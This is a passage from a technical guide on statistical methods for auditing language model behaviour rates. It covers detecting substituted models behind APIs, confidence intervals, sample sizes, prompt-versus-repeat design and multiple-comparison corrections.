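### Detecting a substitute

A service could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. A customer who reads the answers one by one is unlikely to notice. This is the problem that API-TAIL addresses, for models whose weights are public. After fitting one temperature to the whole batch, it gives each answer a score:

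z = Σ(surprisal of each token − expected surprisal) / √Σ(variance of the surprisal)

The surprisal of a token is high when the claimed model would have been unlikely to write it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift the whole batch of answers, and the fitted temperature accounts for most of that shift. Answers from another model tend to stand out individually, so the test counts the answers with z above 3. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than expected from the claimed model under a range of legitimate settings.

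With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on the 26 hosts with no unusual settings. Mei and colleagues then simulated dishonest hosts by replacing 10% of the answers with another model's. The test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which a host might find most convenient. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the test detected that release at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers and the auditor sent 400 requests. One of the two hosts with an added system prompt also passed nearly every time on short answers.

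Closed models are harder to check because the auditor has no copy to compare against. Some methods identify a model from its answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites one, LLMmap, that uses eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. It also cites Cai and colleagues, who concluded that tests based on software alone cannot reliably detect subtle substitutions.

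An auditor who can't rule out substitution can at least work out how much it could matter. If a share ρ of the answers comes from a substitute, the measured rate is

(1 − ρ) × the real model's rate + ρ × the substitute's rate

In the running example, model A's measured rate is 18% and B's is 12%. Suppose A's real rate were also 12% and a substitute model had answered 10% of the requests. To produce the 18%, the substitute would have to go along with the mistake in 72% of its trials, which is possible but not very plausible. A gap of one percentage point would be much easier to explain this way.

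### Retired models

Providers eventually withdraw models. Sarkar collected data between 30 May and 11 June 2026 from a commercial service that hosts open models. By 17 August the service had retired ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in the main results. It retired them in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July. Marks and Vollberg lost their only base model before their main data collection and had to rely on results from February, which used an older wording of the prompts.

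Saving raw outputs is the best protection against a service being retired. Sarkar had kept 293 of them, and used them to correct and re-analyse the study without sending any new requests. But saved outputs are no help with a question that needs a new prompt. If the model is open, somebody may still be able to download the weights and run the prompt, although they probably won't know the retired service's quantisation and settings, so the new answers may not be comparable with the old ones.

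## How many trials one rate needs

A model that samples its answers will rarely show the same rate twice, even with the same settings. In the running example, a model that goes along with a mistake in 10 of its 25 trials could easily do so in 7 or 13 of the next 25, which would move its rate from 40% to 28% or 52%. The auditor wants the *true rate*, which an endless run of trials under the same condition would approach. An average over many prompts can be fairly precise with only a few trials of each, but a claim about one model on one prompt depends entirely on the trials in that cell.

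### The interval around a single rate

If the trials are independent and the behaviour has the same probability p in each, the *standard error* gives the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 30%, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with 10 trials, 4.6 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

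A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is more reliable with few trials. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, and it calculates the standard error from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. Its two ends are

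(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where r is the observed rate and z is 1.96. For an observed rate of 30%, it gives:

| Trials | Times the behaviour occurred | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 11–60% |
| 20 | 6 | 15–52% |
| 50 | 15 | 19–44% |
| 100 | 30 | 22–40% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27–33% |

If a behaviour occurs in 10 of 25 trials, the interval for its rate is 23% to 59%. The auditor can say that the behaviour is neither rare nor nearly universal on this prompt, but not whether it happens more than half the time.

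### Why the textbook method fails with few trials

The textbook method assumes that the observed rate follows a bell-shaped (normal) curve around the true rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and the same arithmetic applies to repeats of one prompt.

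If the behaviour never occurs in ten trials, r(1 − r) is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if ten trials had proved the behaviour impossible. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that redraws many samples from the observed answers, fails in the same way because none of the answers it redraws can show the behaviour. When the behaviour is uncommon, the formula's lower limit can fall below zero. For one occurrence in 10 trials, the formula gives −9% to 29%, while the Wilson interval is 2% to 40%.

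Bowyer and colleagues also tested how often the intervals contain the true rate, by drawing true rates at random between 0% and 100% and simulating thousands of tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all rates, and the shortfall is larger for rare behaviours, which safety audits often measure. If the true rate is 5% and the auditor runs 25 trials, there is a 28% chance of seeing no occurrences and reporting an interval of zero width. At that rate and sample size, the textbook interval contains the true rate about 72% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 97%.

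Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts with all true rates equally likely. For 3 occurrences in 10 trials, the Bayesian interval is 11% to 61%, almost the same as Wilson's. The Bayesian method can also estimate the probability that one model's true rate is higher than another's. If model A shows the behaviour in 10 of 25 trials and model B in 5 of 25, that probability is a little over 90%, although the difference is not significant under the usual test.

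### Behaviour that never appears

Auditors often want to show that a model doesn't do something, and a clean cell looks like good evidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. (A two-sided interval reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit. Its upper limit is about 3.7/n.)

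| Clean trials | Upper 95% limit on the true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model with no failures in 20 trials might still fail one time in eight. In 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% if the model never fails and about 1.6% if it fails once, so a difference of one failure is weak grounds for ranking two models.

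Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often people will use the prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of requests. By that calculation, 300 trials without a failure are still compatible with about 1,000 failures in 100,000 requests.

Broadwater also tested four models on about 90 safety prompts, first with 3 answers per prompt and then with up to 100. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the larger test. This is bound to happen whenever failures are possible but uncommon. A prompt with a 5% failure rate has an 86% chance of showing no failures in 3 trials and less than a 1% chance in 100. The share of prompts with no failures therefore depends heavily on the number of trials, and auditors shouldn't compare it between audits that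 used different numbers of trials. Extra trials make the average failure rate more precise without pushing it up or down.

### Telling two rates apart

Comparing two models takes more trials than describing one, because both rates are uncertain. The usual way to plan a comparison is to choose its *power*, the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For 80% power and the conventional 5% significance level, the number of trials per model is roughly

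n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates.

| True rates | Trials needed per model |
| --- | --- |
| 10% and 50% | about 20 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 30% and 40% | about 350 |
| 12% and 18% | about 550 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

It takes more trials to tell a rate of 30% from 40% than 10% from 20%, even though both gaps are 10 points, because measured rates vary more from sample to sample when the true rate is closer to 50%. Telling 1% from 2% takes thousands of trials, although one rate is double the other.

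An auditor using the running example's 25 trials to compare true rates of 10% and 20% on one prompt would find a significant difference only about 17% of the time. Because the standard error of the difference is 10 points, the observed gap has to reach almost 20 points to count as significant, so any significant gap in the right direction will be at least about twice the real one.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether two rates differ. If one model shows a behaviour in 60 of 200 trials and another in 80 of 200, the Wilson intervals are 24–37% and 33–47%, which overlap. But the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 19 points, which excludes zero. It is also a mistake to treat a non-significant difference as proof that the models are the same, and *BudgetBench* (2026) warns against this in its comparison of memory strategies.

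### Where 3, 20, 30 and 50 come from

Published studies recommend or use very different numbers of repeats, so an auditor could find a precedent for almost any number. The studies differ partly because they estimated different things.

The smallest number comes from Larsen (2026), who tried in *The Instability of Safety* to recover the label that a model's answers get most often. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times each across four temperatures, and a larger Llama model labelled each answer as refusing, partly complying or complying. Larsen then drew smaller samples from the 20 answers and checked whether their majority label matched that of the full set. One answer matched 92.5% of the time, three matched 95.1% and ten matched 97.8%. All 20 match by construction, and overlap with the full set also raises the match rates of the smaller samples.

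Most of that agreement comes from easy cases. For 68% of the prompts, all 20 answers had the same label, so one answer was enough. For the other 32%, a single answer gave the wrong label about 23% of the time, and three answers did about 15% of the time. The October 2026 version of the paper drops the flat rule of three in its abstract and recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when mixing temperatures.

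A majority label also discards the rate. For one request to reproduce a copyrighted passage, the model refused 10 times, partly complied 7 times and fully complied 3 times. The label is "refuse", although a user would have got at least part of the passage half the time. Three samples may be enough to separate prompts a model usually refuses from those it usually doesn't, but they are far too few to measure how often it refuses.

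Broadwater wanted to measure a failure rate and concluded that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. But the published calibration curves average over many prompts, so they are smoother than the curve for any single prompt. The calibration model, Gemma 3N E4B, failed in about 5.5% of trials at temperature 0. For a single prompt with that rate, the estimate has not settled after 20 trials, because its standard error is 5.1 percentage points, about as large as the rate itself. After 50 trials, the standard error is still 3.2 points.

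In the main comparison, Broadwater used 100 samples at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, reasoning that failures become more common as temperature rises. A more common failure takes fewer trials to measure to the same relative precision. In the calibration, though, the failure rate rose only to 7.6% at temperature 1, which would justify about 30% fewer trials rather than the 80% cut from 100 samples to 20.

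Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, used 30 trials per question to measure how much a model's answers shift when an irrelevant sentence comes before the question. In a case study, their estimates stabilised after about 20 trials, and they chose 30 to be cautious. That number won't necessarily suit a rate, because they were estimating a distance between two sets of answers, and two small samples usually differ somewhat even if nothing has changed.

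The figure of 50 comes from *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion, 2026), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated photographs of lecture boards from 1 to 10. The researchers had it rate one photograph 5,000 times, drew subsets of different sizes from the scores, and judged that little improved beyond about 50 runs. For readability, the board got a 9 in 4,324 runs and an 8 in the other 676. With so little variation, 50 runs estimate the average score to within about 0.1 points. For a yes-or-no behaviour with a 30% rate, however, 50 trials give an interval of 19% to 44%.

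They also chose a photograph they considered high-quality, and such boards may be easier to score consistently. With an earlier prompt, scores had a standard deviation of 0.48 for one board and 0.75 for a worse one. The worse board would therefore need about two and a half times as many runs for the same precision.

Even for a single set of answers, the number of trials needed depends on what is being estimated. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) compared estimates from small numbers of repeats with estimates from 100 repeats, using 1,000 prompts. A few repeats were enough to estimate the centre of the distribution of answer lengths, but estimating its spread took more, because the spread depends on unusually long answers. The study used 20 repeats as a compromise between accuracy and computation.

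### Why a plateau is a poor reason to stop

The standard error of a rate or an average is proportional to 1/√n, a curve with no point where it flattens. Each doubling of the number of trials cuts the error by 29%. For a rate of 30%, the error falls from 14.5 percentage points to 10.2 between 10 and 20 trials, from 6.5 to 4.6 between 50 and 100, and from 4.6 to 3.2 between 100 and 200. Broadwater, Wu and colleagues, and Hirschenberger and colleagues all looked for a point where a curve flattens, though Hirschenberger and colleagues report that their error fell roughly as 1/√n.

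The curve looks flat after a while because of how people draw it. Stretching the vertical axis moves the apparent bend to the right, and plotting both axes on logarithmic scales turns the curve into a straight line.

A plot of the running rate is even more misleading. After 50 trials, one more answer can move the observed rate by at most 2 points, so the line gets smoother whatever the model does, even when it is still 10 points away from the true rate.

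*ReasonBENCH* (2025) offers a better reason for stopping. It set a target difference of 5 points and checked whether its intervals were narrow enough to resolve it. In its model comparisons, the median width of the 95% intervals was about 5 points after 3 runs, 3.19 after 10 and 1.85 after 30. The drop from 10 runs to 30 matches 1/√n scaling almost exactly. The intervals were still shrinking at 30 runs, but they were already narrow enough to resolve a 5-point difference.

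### Choosing the width first

An auditor can work backwards in the same way for a single rate. If w is the acceptable margin on either side of the rate, the number of trials is about

n ≈ 3.84 × p(1 − p) / w²

This requires a guess at p, which can come from a small pilot. If there is no basis for a guess, 50% is the safe choice because it gives the largest number of trials.

| Margin on either side | Rate near 10% | Rate near 30% | Rate near 50% |
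| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 35 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 points | 140 | 320 | 380 |
| 3 points | 380 | 900 | 1,070 |

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) plans sample sizes like this for programs that sort texts into two classes. It calls for 99 positive cases to estimate, within 5 points, the share of positive cases that a program catches if that share is about 90%, and 170 if it is about 80%. These figures are lower than the formula above gives because they are for 90% intervals.

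The right margin depends on what somebody will do with the result. A hospital that would reject a model for going along with a dosage error even once in a hundred requests needs about 300 trials of that prompt with no failures. A researcher looking for prompts that split the models sharply can start with 25, which is usually enough to tell 10% from 50%. Running 300 trials in every cell of the running example would take 240,000 trials instead of 20,000, so it makes sense to keep large cells for the few prompts where an exact rate matters.

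*BudgetBench* gives a rougher guide, from 1–3 items per task for checking that the software runs to 100 or more for a published comparison. These figures count test items, not repeats of one prompt. *BudgetBench* adds that the number of items needed depends on the effect the test is meant to detect.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The formulas assume that the auditor chose the number of trials without regard to the results. Stopping as soon as the results look good breaks that assumption. If two models have the same true rate, an auditor who tests once at the end will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. An auditor who tests after each tenth of the trials and stops at the first significant result will wrongly find one about 19% of the time. The reported gap will also tend to be too large, because the auditor stopped when it happened to be wide.

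Repeating a disappointing run has a similar effect. A model with a 5% failure rate has a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. If its developer can try up to three times and publish the first clean run, the chance of having one to publish rises to 74%. Readers would see 20 clean trials and calculate an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate, without knowing about any failures in earlier runs.

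The simplest protection is to write down the number of trials beforehand and report all of them. An auditor who may want to stop early can plan the checks in advance and set a stricter threshold. With ten evenly spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.01 at each one keeps the overall risk of a false difference near 5%.

Broadwater suggests sampling each prompt until the estimate reaches a chosen tolerance. This is much safer than stopping on a favourable result, because the rule doesn't depend on which model is ahead. But it needs a sound confidence interval. The textbook method gives a cell with no occurrences an interval of zero width, so the rule would stop sampling at the first check. If that check came after 10 trials, a behaviour with a true rate of 10% would show no occurrences more than a third of the time, and the auditor would report 0% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval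 for 0 out of 10 runs up to 28%, so the rule would continue sampling.

### Repeats that are not independent

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and that the outcome has the same probability in each. If a service returns one stored answer 25 times, the auditor has only one trial.

Partial dependence is harder to notice. Suppose a gateway sends requests to two hosts, and the model shows the behaviour in 10% of trials on the first and 30% on the second. If both get equal traffic over time, the long-run rate is 20%. But 100 requests sent within a minute might all go to the first host and produce 10 occurrences. The Wilson interval would then be 6% to 17%, which excludes the long-run rate. Another 100 requests sent to the same host in that minute would narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

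Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and warns that intervals based on it may be too narrow. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found evidence of this on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of tool use, where repeated results varied more than independent trials with fixed probabilities of success would. A statistical model that lets these probabilities vary fitted the data much better. The rankings hardly changed, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters most when comparing language models with similar scores.

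An auditor can check for this by spreading the trials over several days and comparing the batches. With ten batches of 30 trials and a true rate of 30%, the batch rates should have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points if the trials are independent. If the standard deviation is 17 points, the variance is about four times the expected value, and the 300 trials give only about as much precision as 75 independent ones.

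## How to divide trials between prompts and repeats, and compare many models

With 1,000 trials for each model, an auditor could run 40 prompts 25 times each, as in the running example, 200 prompts five times each, or 1,000 prompts once each. These designs use the same number of trials but don't estimate the average rate equally precisely. Extra repeats measure a model's behavior on a given prompt more precisely, but they give no information about the prompts the auditor left out.

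### Two sources of variance

Suppose the auditor draws N prompts at random from a large population of similar ones and runs each R times. The variance of a model's true rate from prompt to prompt is the *between-prompt variance*, B. On a prompt with true rate p, a single trial has variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over all prompts is the *within-prompt variance*, W.

Averaging R trials of one prompt divides the sampling noise by R but leaves the differences between prompts alone, so the observed rate for one cell has variance B + W/R. Averaging over N prompts divides all of it by N:

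variance of the average rate = (B + W/R) / N

More prompts shrink both parts, while more repeats shrink only the second.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of trial-to-trial variance that comes from differences between prompts:

ICC = B / (B + W)

It is 0 if the model has the same true rate on every prompt, and 1 if it always shows the behaviour on some prompts and never on the others. If every trial used a new prompt, the variance of the average would be (B + W)/(NR). Dividing the real variance by this gives the *design effect*, the factor by which repeating prompts inflates the variance:

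design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ICC

Here is what 1,000 trials are worth when the ICC is 0.74, a typical value from a study of coding problems described below:

| Prompts × repeats | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error of an 18% rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 × 25 | 18.8 | 53 | 5.3 points |
| 100 × 10 | 7.7 | 131 | 3.4 points |
| 200 × 5 | 4.0 | 253 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |

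Running each of the 40 prompts once would give a standard error of 6.1 points. The other 960 trials reduce it to 5.3, and no number of repeats could reduce it below 5.2.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

Some auditors don't want to generalise to other prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, how well a model does on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in it. The same distinction applies to the rate of any behaviour.

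If the target is the 40 prompts themselves, the differences between them are facts about the test and not a source of error. Only the sampling noise is left, and the variance is W/(NR). For model A's 18% in the running example, again with an ICC of 0.74, the possible standard errors are:

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These 40 prompts | 0.6 points | ±1.2 |
| All 1,000 trials treated as independent | 1.2 points | ±2.4 |
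| Prompts like these | 5.3 points | ±10.3 |

The calculation in the middle row is wrong for both targets, though many people would use it. A company whose 40 prompts cover everything it will ask of the model can use the first row. Claiming that model A goes along with mistakes more often than other models requires the third. Even the third row's interval accounts only for random sampling, so it will be in the wrong place if the auditor has a skewed idea of a typical mistake.

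### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these quantities on real data. They gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and used the site's judge to test each solution. Every model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompt templates. They excluded one problem because five requests for it got no response, which left 99 problems and 15,840 runs.

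The median ICC was 0.74 (range 0.59 to 0.95) for the longer template and 14 of the models, after the team excluded two with inconsistent settings. On average, a model's five runs on a problem either all succeeded or all failed 80% of the time, so repeats had little variation to average out.

GPT-4.1 succeeded in 59.6% of its 495 runs on 99 problems. An interval that treats these runs as independent is 8.6 points wide. It should be 18.2 points wide for estimating the success rate on new problems and 4.1 points wide for the rate on these 99. Across the 14 models, intervals calculated this way were about half the right width for new problems and about twice the right width for the original 99. In simulations, they contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, instead of 95%.

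Zhou and colleagues use a two-level bootstrap to calculate their intervals for new problems. In each of 2,000 rounds, a program draws 99 problems at random from the 99, allowing repeats, then draws five runs from each chosen problem in the same way and records the average. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages.

They also calculated that going from one run to infinitely many would divide the variance by 1 + W/B, or 1/ICC. This factor is 1.34 for the median model, so unlimited repetition would narrow its interval by 14%. The interval would narrow by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, which varied most from run to run relative to the spread between problems.

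In the ranking, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate, including those among the top three. Only gaps of about 7 points or more were clear. That result applies to how the models would rank on new problems. If the claim were only about the 99 problems tested, the published interval widths imply that about nine pairs would separate, rather than three. The ranking is therefore more reliable for this test than the first result suggests, but it's weak evidence about new problems.

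The numbers may not transfer to other audits. All the tasks were Python problems, run at a temperature of 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it. A higher temperature or more problems of middling difficulty would usually increase the within-prompt variance. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that others copy the method and measure their own ICC.

### How much the ICC varies

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how often to repeat a question when auditing the brands that models recommend. The outcome is the number of brands in an answer, and the measure of reliability is

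G = cell variance / (cell variance + residual variance / n)

where the cell variance is the variance between cells, the residual variance is the noise within them, and n is the number of runs. With one run, G is the same thing as the ICC. It shows how well the cells' averages can be told apart.

G at five runs was 0.96 for 250 different questions put to three models, but G was only 0.27 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52) for five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts put to Gemini. Gemini's residual variance was not much higher on the gift question (0.082) than on the 250 questions (0.069). The cell variance was much lower, at 0.006 against 0.378, because the five versions produced nearly the same number of brands. Reliability here depended mostly on how much the prompts differed from one another.

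These are corrected figures. In the first version of the paper, the analysis notebook had replaced the study's data with synthetic data, and one field that was supposed to count brands counted the word "Research" instead. Żatuchin had used the results to recommend fixed tiers of 5 to 7 runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmatory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. The corrected version withdraws the tiers and sets the number of runs from a pilot:

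n = 4 × residual variance / cell variance

This is the number of runs, n, at which G equals 0.8. It is 1 for the 250 questions and 56 for the gift question, but the gift question data are compatible with anything from 19 runs being enough to no finite number being enough.

Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the protocol in a commercial product. The five studies behind the paper come from the same research group. The best evidence for the pilot rule is a preregistered check on three data sets from other teams, none about brands. Variances estimated from the first ten runs predicted the measured reliability of averages to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases. Ten of those cases tested averages of 20 or 50 runs, and the rest tested averages of fewer than ten. The rule deserves more trust than any particular number in the paper because it held up on other teams' data and the fixed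 tiers did not.

An audit can be highly reliable and still fail to detect a difference on a single prompt. In Żatuchin's simulations of one model and one prompt under two conditions, five runs per condition had a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large effect with a standard rank test. Raising that chance to 80% took 15 to 25 runs.

The ICC can also differ between two measures of the same answers. In the plastic-bottle study by Haase and colleagues, repeats accounted for 11% of the variance in originality but 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. For a single model, the variance between prompts combines the prompt effect and the prompt-by-model interaction, so the published shares imply an ICC of about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas.

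| What the study measured | ICC | Independent trials that 40 × 25 would be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving a coding problem, median model | 0.74 | 53 |
| Brands named by Gemini, 250 different questions | 0.85 | 47 |
| Brands named by Gemini, five versions of one question | 0.07 | 380 |
| Originality of ideas | 0.82 | 48 |
| Number of ideas | 0.31 | 120 |

The average score does not determine the ICC either. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. When judging whether arguments were logically valid, they were less consistent on each question and varied less from question to question.

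### What a new prompt costs

If prompts were free, the best design would always be to run each one once. But somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues suppose that a new prompt costs c_p and a single run costs c_g, so a budget pays for N = budget / (c_p + R × c_g) prompts. Putting this into the variance formula and looking for the smallest result gives

best R = √( (W / B) × (c_p / c_g) )

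On their data, five runs per problem would be the best choice if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. The exact ratio matters little. If a problem cost a tenth of that, using five runs would make the interval 9% wider than the best number of runs would on the same budget. If it cost ten times as much, the interval would be about 1% wider.

Running each prompt at least twice also lets an auditor separate B from W. With a single run of each prompt, the auditor can calculate a valid interval for new prompts, but can't calculate the interval for the fixed set or tell whether repeats would help. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half their problems predicted the ICC on the other half to within about 0.1 on average. A pilot also needs many prompts. The gift question had ten runs of each version, but five versions were too few to estimate the variance between them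 well.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models get the same prompts, some of the between-prompt variance cancels. The variance of the difference between their average rates is

(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B) / N

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each model's cell rates across prompts, and r is the correlation between the two sets of rates. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.4, the correlation is 0.6, and there are 100 prompts. With separate prompts for each model, r would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 points. With shared prompts it is 3.6 points. Getting the same precision from separate prompts would take 250 for each model.

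The calculation is easy. The auditor subtracts B's rate from A's on each prompt, takes the standard deviation of the differences and divides by √N.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) brought this method and several others from established statistics to language model testing, where people mostly reported scores without error bars. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calls the gain from shared prompts "free" because even unrelated models' scores are likely to be correlated across questions.

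Pairing also makes repeats more useful. It removes the part of the prompt effect that the models share but not the interaction or the sampling noise, so noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. In the plastic-bottle data, the ICC for originality falls from 0.82 for one model's average to about 0.53 for a difference between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller, especially where sampling noise exceeds the variation from the choice of questions.

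This helps explain why Miller seems more optimistic about repeats. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. That example compares two models on the same questions and assumes true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which gives each model an ICC of only a third. The 14% limit, by contrast, applies to one model's score on problems that it nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

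Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeats. Temperature 0 removes the sampling noise by pushing every cell's rate to 0% or 100%. But Miller shows that it also triples the between-prompt variance on true-or-false questions with evenly spread true rates.

In the running example, suppose models A and B each have an ICC of 0.74 and their true rates correlate at 0.6. With 40 prompts and 25 repeats of each, the standard error of their 6-point difference is 0.8 points for these prompts and 4.4 points for similar prompts. The auditor can be confident that A went along with mistakes more often on this test, but not that it would on another 40 similar prompts. With 200 prompts and five repeats of each, the standard error for similar prompts falls to 2.1 points, and a 6-point difference would be significant.

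Standard errors should also account for related prompts, such as ten wordings of one request or several questions about one passage, because these are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* addresses this by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

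### Mixed models and small samples

A *generalized linear mixed model* estimates all these quantities together. For a yes-or-no behaviour it could take the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = model effect + prompt effect + interaction

where p is the true rate in one cell. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. The equation is "mixed" because it treats the two kinds of effect differently. The auditor cares about each language model by name, so each gets its own estimate. The prompts stand for a larger population, so what matters is mainly how widely their effects spread.

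Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. The method requires more assumptions than averaging does, but the auditor can check some of them against the data.

Leaving a term out of the statistical model can make the standard error too large or too small without any warning. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Its first analysis had a term for the subject but none for the individual question, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference between models. Adding the question term lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the simple paired calculation. In an audit with repeats, leaving out the interaction term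 makes the standard error too small, because the program treats 25 repeats of one prompt as 25 separate pieces of evidence about the difference between two models.

Some tests are so expensive that each model gets only a handful of trials. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian mixed models for these cases, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. These models rely on *partial pooling*, which pulls each estimate towards its group's average, most strongly where there is least data. Suppose a language model shows a behaviour in 20% of trials on average across similar prompts, and the analysis gives that average the weight of five trials. If the behaviour occurs in 3 of 3 trials on one prompt, the estimate for that prompt is 50% instead of 100%. If it occurs in 25 of 25, the estimate is 87%.

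That is usually a sensible correction, but with so few trials the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions, so an auditor should check whether other reasonable assumptions change the answer. The framework also has a risky rule that treats two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A model with very few trials has an interval so wide that it could contain almost any other model's, so the rule could call two models equivalent only because one of them wasn't tested enough. Setting a margin for equivalence in advance avoids this.

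### Twenty models make 190 pairs

The running example has 20 models, which make 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). If all 20 had the same true average, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce nine or ten false differences on average. With the standard errors above, the highest and lowest of these equal models would also typically differ by about 12 points on 40 prompts with 25 repeats each, and by 5 to 6 points on 200 prompts with 5 repeats each.

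Mandujano Reyes simulated four equal models, which make six pairs. Uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

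The cost of a correction depends on how many comparisons the auditor plans. For 200 prompts and five repeats, the Bonferroni thresholds are:

| Comparisons planned in advance | Gap needed, in standard errors | Gap needed, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One named pair | 1.96 | 4.2 |
| One model against the other 19 | 3.01 | 6.4 |
| All 190 pairs | 3.65 | 7.7 |

The 6-point gap between A and B passes only if the auditor chose that pair before seeing the results. Choosing it because it looked interesting in the results is equivalent to testing all 190 pairs.

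In the comparison of six open models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three was not significant in the mixed-effects model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. Both analyses were reasonable, so a reader shouldn't put much weight on whether that pair met the cutoff.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that their method needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. Partial pooling shrinks chance differences, which reduces the number of false differences reported. But the amount of shrinkage depends on the assumptions, and pooling doesn't guarantee that the chance of reporting at least one false difference stays at 5%.

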